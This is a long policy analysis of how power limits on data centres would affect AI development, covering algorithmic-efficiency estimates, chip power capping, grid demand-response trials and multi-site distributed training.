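A better training method gets more learning out of each operation. For example, many developers used to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this after research published in 2022 produced better models from the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two ways researchers measure this kind of progress: the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability, and the rise in capability from a fixed amount of computation.

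In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had fallen about threefold a year. Ho's later estimates are higher. In 2025, his team's main method gave sixfold a year, and its alternatives gave tenfold and twentyfold. The best guess, from February 2026, is tenfold a year and includes post-training, the further training on tasks and feedback after the initial run on text.

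MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly developers can match a capability that already exists. Developers who are catching up can copy methods and distil existing models, so the estimate is weak evidence of how fast a leader could advance on fixed power.

Experiments that control more conditions give much lower rates of improvement. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses records from a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest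 recipe and text together gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

The experiment's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about four million times less than the 20 MW site's 90-day run. Small models gain a lot from carefully filtered text because they can't absorb much. Large models may do better with a bigger, messier collection, and some changes to the training recipe help only at large scale. The experiment also left out post-training and text written by other AI models, which probably account for much of recent progress. A rate of 1.6 is therefore a reasonable low case, but I would be surprised if the leading companies' rate were that low.

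Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the sceptical case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs $73 instead of $43,000, about 600 times less. Byrnes's rough breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the code to the machine. Gains from tuning are limited because a number format can't go below one bit. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, add up to less than a tenfold gain.

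### Two years at constant power

Suppose a government freezes a developer's electrical power for two years while a rival's doubles every year. The power required to train leading models has recently been doubling each year, according to Epoch AI. New chips perform about 40% more operations per joule each year. The table shows each developer's effective compute after two years as a multiple of today's, assuming both have training runs of the same length and the same rate of algorithmic progress.

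| Algorithmic gain per year | Frozen power, same chips | Frozen power, new chips | Doubling power, new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (low) | 2.6 | 5 | 20 |
| 3× (2024 estimate) | 9 | 18 | 71 |
| 10× (2026 best guess) | 100 | 196 | 784 |

Even the smallest number in the table is a problem for a government that wants to keep AI below a fixed level of capability. After two years of software progress at that rate, the 20 MW site's run of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP on its existing H100s would match a run of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP with today's software. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP. A site at the Senate bill's size threshold could therefore produce a model roughly equal to recent frontier models, unless the government lowered the cap in the meantime.

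With new chips, the capped developer has a quarter of the rival's effective compute in every row, because both benefit from the same algorithms. With its old chips, it has about an eighth.

With new chips and tenfold algorithmic progress, the capped developer would reach the rival's two-year level about six months late. At threefold progress it would be a year late, and at 1.6-fold about 21 months late. If software improves quickly and the capped developer gets all the improvements, a two-year freeze delays it fairly little.

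### Efficiency research needs computers too

The table assumes that the capped developer's algorithms improve as fast as the rival's. They may improve more slowly, because researchers find efficiencies by running experiments, and the capped developer has less computing for them. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run uses less than a quarter of the computing for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, dead ends and models that the companies never release. On the 20 MW site, a 90-day run takes a quarter of the year, so a developer that divided its computing the same way would need the whole year for research and development and have no time left to serve customers.

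Small experiments can't fully replace big ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas help only large models and are hard to discover without training one.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this dependence into an equation. In the long run, their model gives:

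growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental computing

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithms also improve half as fast on that scale.

Applying the equation to the table puts the capped developer much further behind. Its computing grows 1.4-fold a year from better chips, while the rival's grows 2.8-fold because its power also doubles. On a logarithmic scale, the capped developer's computing grows about a third as fast, so an algorithmic gain of 10× a year would shrink to 2.1× for that developer. After two years, it would have about 9 times today's effective compute instead of 196 times. The rival would still have 784 times, a lead of almost 90 to 1. At the low rate of algorithmic gain, 1.6× a year, the lead would be about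 7 to 1.

So fast algorithmic progress weakens a cap if the capped developer shares in it, but strengthens the cap if progress depends on the developer's own computing. The 90-to-1 figure shows how much a cap's effect depends on which of these is assumed. It is too high for a period as short as two years, because the equation describes the long run and researchers would start with a stock of half-tested ideas.

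Whitfill and colleagues also tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the length of task a model could complete rose fairly steadily with training computation. This supports the part of their model that links computation to capability, but it doesn't test the part that matters here, which is whether a lack of experiments slows the discovery of better algorithms.

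*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some historical evidence on how much progress depends on scale. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations helped little, and their gains overlapped. Together, the ones tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

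The big exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of computation gives a 352-fold advantage. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this switch and the better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct.

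If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ones whose benefits grew as developers scaled up. A developer that cannot scale up already has the transformer's benefit at its current scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including energy limits, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

However, their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation. Capabilities have also kept improving while training computation grew little, which Ho thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If data is the main driver, a cap would slow progress less, although producing and testing data also takes computing.

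A capped developer can also use other people's discoveries. All the recipes and text in Patel and Han's experiment were public. If only one country imposes a cap, laboratories elsewhere will keep running experiments, and some of what they learn will spread. A cap that covered all the leading developers would slow those experiments, so it would probably restrain AI much more than the simple table shows.

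AI systems that do research could ease the bottleneck, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out. One early sign of this is that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments they design, so under a power cap, a developer that runs more automated researchers has less electricity for testing their ideas.

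### Why savings usually lead to more electricity use

Without a cap, efficiency hasn't reduced AI's total electricity use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a token from a model of given performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 50 million in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% that year, even as the energy used per AI task fell rapidly. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030.

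Economists call this a rebound, in which a saving makes each use cheaper and people respond by using more. Here the increase in use has exceeded the saving, partly because AI has also become more useful and companies have built larger models. There is little evidence that better software will relieve the grid without a limit.

A cap changes this once the site is drawing all the power the cap allows. Extra demand can then no longer raise the site's electricity use, so the whole saving becomes extra output. At Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, a 20 MW site could answer about 2 billion prompts a day, compared with about 60 million at the 2024 figure. A government that capped the site at 20 MW to slow AI would therefore still see it answer 33 times as many prompts.

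The operator could also use the saved electricity for training or longer answers. If demand still exceeded what the site could supply, prices would rise and less valuable uses would drop out. Some customers would move to sites outside the cap, so total electricity use could keep growing even if every capped site stayed within its limit.

### From training to inference

Developers can now improve answers by using more computation when the model responds. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in text before it answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models achieved results that would otherwise have required about ten times as much training computation. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

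Much of the energy use recurs with every answer. In the Michigan measurements, a response to a reasoning problem used 4,625 joules on average, 25 times the 184 joules for a conversational reply. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that making answers 15 times longer raises the energy per query 13-fold, to 3.9 Wh. The range is wider still for agents, with the chips using about 1.1 Wh for a standard request and about 50 Wh for one with reasoning, according to IEA estimates in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

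A limit on the energy of training runs would not cover energy shifted to inference, so developers would have a strong incentive to train models less and have them reason more. A cap on the whole site is harder to escape this way because it covers both uses. If the operator of the 20 MW site gives half the power to inference, the 90-day training run takes 180 days.

But the site-wide cap restricts the number of difficult answers much more than their quality. The 20 MW site could complete at most 9.6 million agent requests with reasoning per day at 50 Wh each, and fewer after cooling and other overheads. That is far too few for a service with a billion users, but plenty for a company using its best model for its own research.

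## Can power-management software meet a limit without giving up computation?

Power-management software keeps a site's electricity use under a ceiling by changing how fast the chips run, and when, without changing the AI model. If the limit applies only in the few hours a year when the grid is short of power, a site can comply and lose a fraction of a percent of its yearly computation. The software helps much less with a limit on yearly energy, and hardly at all with a limit on the power a site is built to draw.

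### Slowing a chip saves more power than speed

When a chip reaches its power cap, its control software lowers the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. A slower clock also lets the chip run at a lower voltage, and the power used in switching its transistors depends on both:

switching power ∝ voltage² × frequency

If voltage fell in proportion to frequency, a chip running 10% slower would use 27% less switching power. Each job would take 11% longer, so the switching energy per job would fall by only 19%. Real chips save less, because some of their power doesn't depend on clock speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) found that slowing an NVIDIA H200's clock to a fifth of its speed during text generation cut power by only about a third.

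MIT has used power caps across its whole Supercloud, a research system with 448 V100 GPUs. Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory says in MIT Sloan's *What is power capping?* that the laboratory limits its processors to 150 or 250 watts, about 60% to 80% of full power, for both training and inference. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) measured how several caps affected speed and energy use.

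| Chip and cap | Work | Speed | GPU energy per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 at 200 W | Training three kinds of model | Under 5% slower | 10–20% less |
| V100 at 100 W | Training the same models | 30–40% slower | 40–60% less |
| A100 at 175 W | Generating text with a 65-billion-parameter model | 5–7% slower | 22–24% less |
| A100 at 150 W | Generating text with the same model | 15–22% slower | 33–35% less |

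The effect across the whole system was much smaller. The average job drew only about 70 watts per GPU, well under any of these caps, because researchers often left their GPUs partly idle. Caps lowered the average draw by about 10 watts, or about 5 watts when the team compared similar jobs. Chips in a commercial training cluster are busier, so a cap would probably save more power there. Zhao and colleagues also warn that users who notice slower jobs may ask for more GPUs, which could cancel the saving.

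A site at its power limit can use the power it saves to run more chips. In the 20 MW example site, capping the H100s at 80% of their maximum power would reduce the server power per GPU from about 1,275 watts to 1,135, so the site could run about 14,100 GPUs instead of 12,549. If each ran 5% slower, as the V100s did at worst, the site would do about 7% more computation on the same power. The gain is modest because the cap doesn't reduce the power used by the rest of the server. The operator would also have to buy about 1,550 more GPUs.

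### When a cap has no effect

A power cap has no effect if the chip never reaches it. Fraunhofer IIS reports that an H200 rated at 700 watts drew 137 to 290 watts while generating text. Caps from 280 to 700 watts changed its speed by less than 3%. The chip draws so little power because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

Lowering the clock directly works better, because the chip then uses less power even while it waits for memory. In the full study behind the Fraunhofer figures, Ma and colleagues tested this and saved up to 32% of the GPU's energy while slowing its work by less than 1%.

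The full study also found that a cap can slow the chip when it generates long answers to many requests at once. Under those conditions, the chip drew close to 700 watts with some models, and a 280-watt cap slowed them by up to 44%. Operators of busy commercial services would want to process many requests at once, so caps may matter more there than Fraunhofer's summary suggests. The team also tested a single GPU with small models of about 4 billion parameters, in a software mode that leaves the chip idle between steps. More efficient software would fill those gaps and raise the power draw.

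Setting a power cap too low can waste energy. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two newer GPUs, each rated at 600 watts. When the server answered one request at a time, each GPU drew about 420 watts. A 400-watt cap saved a little power without slowing the model. A 300-watt cap slowed it by a factor of 3.1 and raised the energy per token 2.5-fold, so the server used about a fifth less power but produced two-thirds less text per second. But when requests arrived at four per second and the server could batch them, it used slightly less energy per token at 300 watts than at 400.

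A rule requiring operators to cap every chip at half its rated power would therefore have cut this server's output on single requests by two-thirds, but left most of the text generation on the H200 unaffected.

### Moving work out of the peak

Besides capping chip power, software that manages a whole site can pause a training job after saving its progress, give a job fewer GPUs, or delay its start until the grid has power to spare. In a 2012 study, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had already found that ordinary data centres could typically shed 10% of their load within 6 to 15 minutes.

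Two recent trials on AI hardware, in Phoenix and London, used software from Emerald AI, which has a commercial interest in the results. Most authors on both papers are Emerald AI staff, and the company has raised $150 million for the software, as Dina (2026) reports in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*.

The Phoenix trial, in May 2025, used 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes two events timed to the local grids' peaks. In each, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% from its average base load, hold the cut for three hours, and take 15 minutes to ramp down and back up. It met the target both times.

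The cluster did give up some computation. The team labelled each job with the largest slowdown its user would accept: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software kept every job within its label, but all the jobs that trained models from scratch were allowed to slow by up to 50%. It left jobs labelled "none" alone, and live services such as chatbots usually fall in that group because they can't be delayed. The team had also measured each job's power and speed beforehand, which would be harder at a site where customers bring new work every day.

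The London trial was a harder test of the control software. In December 2025, a cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a Nebius data centre ran for five days while National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent it instructions, some without warning. Engadget's *AI data centers could reduce power draw on demand, study says* reports more than 200 simulated grid events, but *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 events, with more than 200 separate power targets.

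The cluster met every target. One test replayed the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. Others imitated the surge in demand when British viewers put the kettle on during a football match. In the longest tests, the cluster kept its power use 10% to 40% lower for two to ten hours. The highest-priority jobs ran at almost full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others.

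These results may not carry over to a very large site. The London cluster drew 130 kW, while a 100 MW site would draw nearly 800 times as much and have its own cooling plant to control. Williams and colleagues list fine-tuning, training and batch inference jobs, which can mostly wait. A site that devotes all its chips to one training run has no low-priority jobs to slow, so it has to slow the whole run. NVIDIA plans to operate a flexible 100 MW site in Virginia, which should be a much better test.

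Williams and colleagues also moved inference between two Oracle clusters, one in Virginia and one in Chicago, each with 80 H100s. They capped the Virginia GPUs at 375 watts for three hours, and software automatically sent some of the simulated requests to Chicago. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW, and answers from Virginia began about 30 milliseconds later on average. This helps Virginia's grid and meets a local limit by using electricity in Illinois, but that electricity would count towards a limit covering both sites.

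### Batteries and hot weather

A battery lets a site reduce its grid demand without slowing any chips. Covering a 25 MW cut for three hours takes 75 MWh of storage. The battery must recharge afterwards and loses some energy in the process, so the site's total electricity use goes up slightly.

Batteries are much less useful for the long summer peaks that cooling causes. In *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026) simulate a liquid-cooled site whose PUE averages below 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. These peaks can last 5 to 12 hours a day for months. A battery large enough to cover them is expensive and may not have time to recharge on a short, warm night. Using the backup battery instead leaves the site with less protection against a power cut.

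Cooling also affects how many computers an operator installs. At 20 MW, a PUE of 1.05 leaves 19 MW for computers, but a PUE of 1.15 leaves 17.4 MW. An operator that installs 17.4 MW of computers to suit the hottest day leaves some of its power allowance unused for most of the year. It could instead install 19 MW and slow the computers on hot afternoons, which would keep it within the same limit and produce more computation over the year. Evaporative cooling reduces the summer peak further, though a very large site may need millions of gallons of water a day.

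Ren and colleagues point out that in many data centres the operator doesn't control the computers. Companies that rent space to other firms account for more than half of U.S. data centre energy use, and they can't simply pause a tenant's training run.

### How much the grid could add

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the existing U.S. power system could take on 76 GW of new load, about 10% of current peak demand, if the new customers made brief cuts totalling 0.25% of their potential yearly energy use.

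The study used nine years of hourly demand data from 22 grid regions, which cover 95% of the country's peak. It treated each region's record summer and winter demand as the most that region could serve. It then added a constant new load and counted any energy above that ceiling as curtailment. The load was increased until the average cut reached 0.25% a year. At that level, curtailment happens in about 85 hours a year, and each event lasts 1.7 hours on average. In 88% of those hours, the new customers keep at least half their power. With cuts of 1% a year, the estimate rises to 126 GW.

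The study leaves out transmission lines, so a region could have enough power plants and still be unable to deliver electricity to a particular site. It also leaves out limits on how quickly power plants can change their output. But grid operators keep reserves above the highest demand they have seen, so the estimate could be too low in some regions. Norris and colleagues call the 76 GW figure a first-order estimate, and it doesn't show that developers could connect that much right away.

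A second Duke study, summarised in the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), models the economics and finds that flexible data centres could reduce the need for new gas plants by 10% to 50% over the next decade. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* notes that the modelling leaves out cloud customers' strict availability requirements and the question of how to enforce a cut. It also reports that Norris has since taken an energy policy job at Google.

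In the first Duke study, curtailment means drawing less power from the grid, which a customer can do by generating power on site or sending work elsewhere. The new data centres might therefore lose less than 0.25% of their computation.

Operators are interested in flexible power use because it could get them a faster grid connection. Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched an alliance to promote this exchange in September 2026 (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). EPRI had already published a method for arranging it, with support from Meta and several utilities (Semafor, 2026, *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch*). In June, though, utilities and data centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines (Trabish, 2026, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*). If the exchange works as its supporters hope, it will protect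 the grid and increase the amount of AI.

### A 100 MW site over a year

Suppose a 100 MW site runs at full power all year and uses 876,000 MWh. The grid operator asks it to shed 25 MW for 60 hours:

25 MW × 60 hours = 1,500 MWh

1,500 ÷ 876,000 ≈ 0.17%

That is the energy the site uses in 15 hours of normal operation.

How much computation a site loses depends on how it makes the cut. Slowing the chips moderately reduces computation by a smaller percentage than it reduces power. Pausing servers may reduce computation by a larger percentage than power, because a paused server still draws some power. A site with spare capacity at other times can catch up later and lose nothing over the year, but one that always runs at full power can't make up the 15 hours.

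### Peak, annual and rated limits

An operator can therefore meet a limit on demand at grid peaks with little loss of computation. If the limit applies at every hour of the year, rescheduling work doesn't help, but the operator can cap each chip's power and run more chips within the limit. In the 20 MW example, this gives about 7% more computation than running fewer chips at full speed, so a year-round limit still restricts AI, though slightly less than a simple count of chips would suggest.

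A limit on annual energy is harder to meet with power management, because a job postponed until 3 a.m. uses the same energy as it would have at 3 p.m. The operator has to use less energy per operation. Capping the example site's H100s at 80% would reduce its energy use by 11% and its computation by about 5%, so software could prevent much of the computation loss from a small energy cut. If the government halved the energy the site could use each year, the same cap would leave it with only about 53% of its former computation. Capping the chips much harder wouldn't help, because jobs would take longer and the rest of the server would draw power for the extra time. A site that mostly generates text could do better by lowering its chips' clock speed, though those savings are also limited.

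A software cap doesn't help an operator meet a limit on rated capacity, such as the one in New York's Executive Order 62. This is true even if the operator's 700-watt chips draw less than 300 watts in practice. The operator can remove the cap as easily as it set it, and the chips can then draw their full power, so a regulator that wants to limit how much power a site could draw has good reason to ignore the cap. To comply, the operator would have to install fewer chips, or chips that do more computation per rated watt.

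### Problems with the measurements

A peak limit must specify the interval over which demand is measured. If a rule averages demand over an hour, a site with a 100 MW limit can still draw 120 MW for half an hour, as long as it draws 80 MW for the next. That could overload equipment, and AI training can cause large swings in power as thousands of chips start and stop together. Ren and colleagues' planning model uses intervals of 15 minutes or an hour and leaves faster changes to batteries or the grid operator. Protecting wires and transformers requires shorter intervals than that, but a rule meant to slow AI can use long ones, because the lower computation in the second half hour offsets the extra in the first.

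Some electricity charges depend on demand in only a few intervals each year. In Texas, a large customer's demand charge depends on how much power it draws at the grid's seasonal peaks, and Norris and colleagues note that this charge can make up more than 30% of the customer's annual bill. A data centre that correctly predicts those peaks can save a lot of money by briefly cutting its power use during them.

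The measured reduction also depends on where the meter is. The Phoenix team measured power at the GPUs, but Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings missed 41% to 45% of their server's energy use. If the Phoenix servers were similar and their other parts kept drawing the same power, a 25% cut at the GPUs would have reduced the servers' total power by only about 14%. The London team checked its GPU readings against meters on the racks, which makes its percentages more reliable. A utility would want the figure at the grid connection, which also includes cooling.

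Baselines are the hardest part of the accounting. A baseline is an estimate of what the site would have drawn without the request to cut, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose a site rated at 100 MW normally draws 80 MW on a summer afternoon. A 25% cut from its normal demand would require it to shed 20 MW, but a 25% cut from its rated capacity would require only 5 MW, because the site already draws 20 MW less than its rating.

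An estimate based on recent demand can also be wrong, because AI jobs start and finish at irregular times. If a large training run ends just before the grid operator's request, the site's power falls anyway, and the data centre may get credit for it. In Phoenix, where the team had studied every job in advance, Emerald AI's predictions of power use were typically off by about 4.5%. At a 100 MW site, an error of that size would be 4.5 MW, nearly a fifth of a 25 MW cut. The data centre's operator also knows its job schedule much better than the utility does, and it gains from a high estimate if the utility pays for each megawatt it sheds. These payments can be large enough that a cryptocurrency company in Texas earned more in one month from cutting its demand than from mining Bitcoin.

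A fixed ceiling avoids this dispute. If the contract requires the site to draw no more than 75 MW during an event, the utility can check compliance with only a meter and a clock. The utility also has to set terms for the period after the event, because postponed jobs can all restart together and create a new peak. The Phoenix utilities dealt with this by requiring the cluster to stay below its earlier baseline when the event ended.

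## Can one training run be divided among many smaller sites?

An operator can spread a training run over several sites so that each stays under its power limit. Companies have already trained large models this way, and the run slows down very little if the links between sites are fast. Total electricity use stays the same or rises, so splitting a run gets around only those limits that apply to each site separately.

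### Why developers train in one place

A model learns in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which lists how much to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients, and none can start the next step until the averaging is done.

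A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange of gradients for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days over home internet connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so training would last roughly 5,000 years. Developers avoid this delay by putting the chips close together and connecting them with very fast links.

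### How low-communication training works

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that greatly reduces how much data the sites exchange. Covenant-72B, the largest model known to have been trained over the ordinary internet, used a successor called SparseLoCo. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

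Each site starts with a full copy of the 72.7-billion-parameter model and trains it on its own share of the text for 30 steps without contacting the other sites. This alone cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of 30.

After the 30 steps, the site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its update, which it compresses before sending. Out of every 4,096 numbers, it keeps only the 64 largest and rounds each to 2 bits. It also needs 12 bits per number to record the position. Compared with sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, the saving is:

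(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The site stores whatever it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes that keep pointing the same way eventually get through. Finally, every site downloads the others' updates and applies their average:

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − α × average update

Here α sets the size of the change. If α is 1 and there is no compression, the new model is the average of all the sites' copies. The sites then start another 30 steps from this shared model.

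Together, the local steps and the compression reduce each site's outgoing data about 4,400-fold. In the published timings, the sites computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging data, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet with a much smaller model, was 82%.

These were probably not home connections, though. Each compressed update was still about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second per node, which roughly matches that speed only if it applies to each of a site's eight GPUs.

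### What division costs

The sites' copies drift apart during the local steps, and their average is a little worse than a model trained on all the text together. DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 local steps, but the loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so the sites need 1.5 times as much to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one site. That is an extrapolation from experiments with very few copies.

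Google's newer results are more encouraging for divided training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight separate groups of chips. The models did about as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones, averaging 64.1% against 64.4% in the comparison that Douillard (2026) highlights in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Benchmark averages are noisy enough to hide a modest loss of efficiency, so this doesn't rule out Epoch AI's estimate. But the team also found that the method compares better with conventional training as models get larger, which suggests that the penalty at frontier scale could be well below 1.5.

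Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites train without waiting for each other. In the original DiLoCo, every site has to finish its local steps before averaging can begin, so one slow or broken site delays all the others. In the new version, each site sends its model in 24 pieces, one per step, and keeps training while the data travels. A central program combines whatever has arrived and doesn't wait for sites that are down. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

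For extremely large clusters, dividing the run can save more computing time than it uses up. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. Conventional training spent 58% of the cluster's time on useful work, even with software that drops broken chips and carries on, compared with 88% for training in eight decoupled groups. Idle chips still draw power, so division would save some electricity here. The 20 MW example site has only about 12,500 chips, and in the same model a cluster of roughly that size already does useful work about 99% of the time, so splitting it up would gain almost nothing.

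The method also suits sites that have electricity only some of the time. In one experiment, extra groups of chips joined a small training run for part of each simulated day. The run used the same total computation as a normal run but finished in 62% of the time, with no clear loss of quality. An operator could therefore train wherever the grid has spare power, and could accept the brief cuts that utilities ask for even more easily.

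Memory is a harder constraint, because every site needs enough of it to train a full copy of the model. Cruz notes in *Orion-100B* that the participant with the least memory therefore limits the size of the model, and that few people can contribute a set of eight B200 GPUs, which costs about $50 an hour. His company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model so that each GPU holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This removes the memory limit, but the GPUs must communicate within every training step. The company compressed that traffic 64-fold and trained a 100-billion-parameter model across five U.S. data centres at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place.

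### The largest divided runs so far

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023 and trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, got 65.6%. LLaMA-2 did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 84.3% and Covenant-72B scored 80.6%.

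This comparison favours Covenant-72B, which was trained on newer, better-filtered web text. It still shows that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the result as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind. But cost ended the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. It tested the system and did not produce a useful model. Pluralis, another company, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. It had to cope with unreliable machines and mixed hardware as well as slow connections.

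These runs are small compared with a conventional one. In August 2026 the Marin project, part of the nonprofit Open Athena, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The run is planned to last about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). It uses 11 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and a planned 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The planned computation is more than five times Covenant-72B's.

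The table compares these runs with Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in late 2025.

| Run | Where the chips are | FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | Five data centres, over the internet | 7 × 10^20 | 1/700,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites at a time, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
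| Marin 535B (planned total) | 11 racks | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/190 |
| The 20 MW example site, 90 days | One site | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1/13 |
| Grok 4 | xAI's data centre | about 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But at the 20-fold rate, the largest internet run should have passed 10^24 FLOP well before the end of 2026. Covenant-72B reached half that amount in March, and no larger internet run appears to have followed.

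The main obstacle is getting enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, half of what the 20 MW site does in 90 days. Companies that can afford frontier-scale computing have little reason to use the public internet, since they can build their own sites and lay fibre between them.

### Linking 23 large sites

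Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) outlines a plan for a 10 GW training run, which no single location in the United States could easily power. The plan would put a data centre next to each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connect the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable.

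In the plan, all 23 sites exchange full gradients at every step instead of using DiLoCo, so each operation contributes as much to training as it would in one building. The exchange has to be quick enough, however. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on about 1.1 billion tokens per step. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete a step about every five seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, which would make the run at most 5% longer.

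Light travels the length of the cable in 24 milliseconds, so most of the quarter-second goes on sending the data. Sending it that fast requires a connection of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

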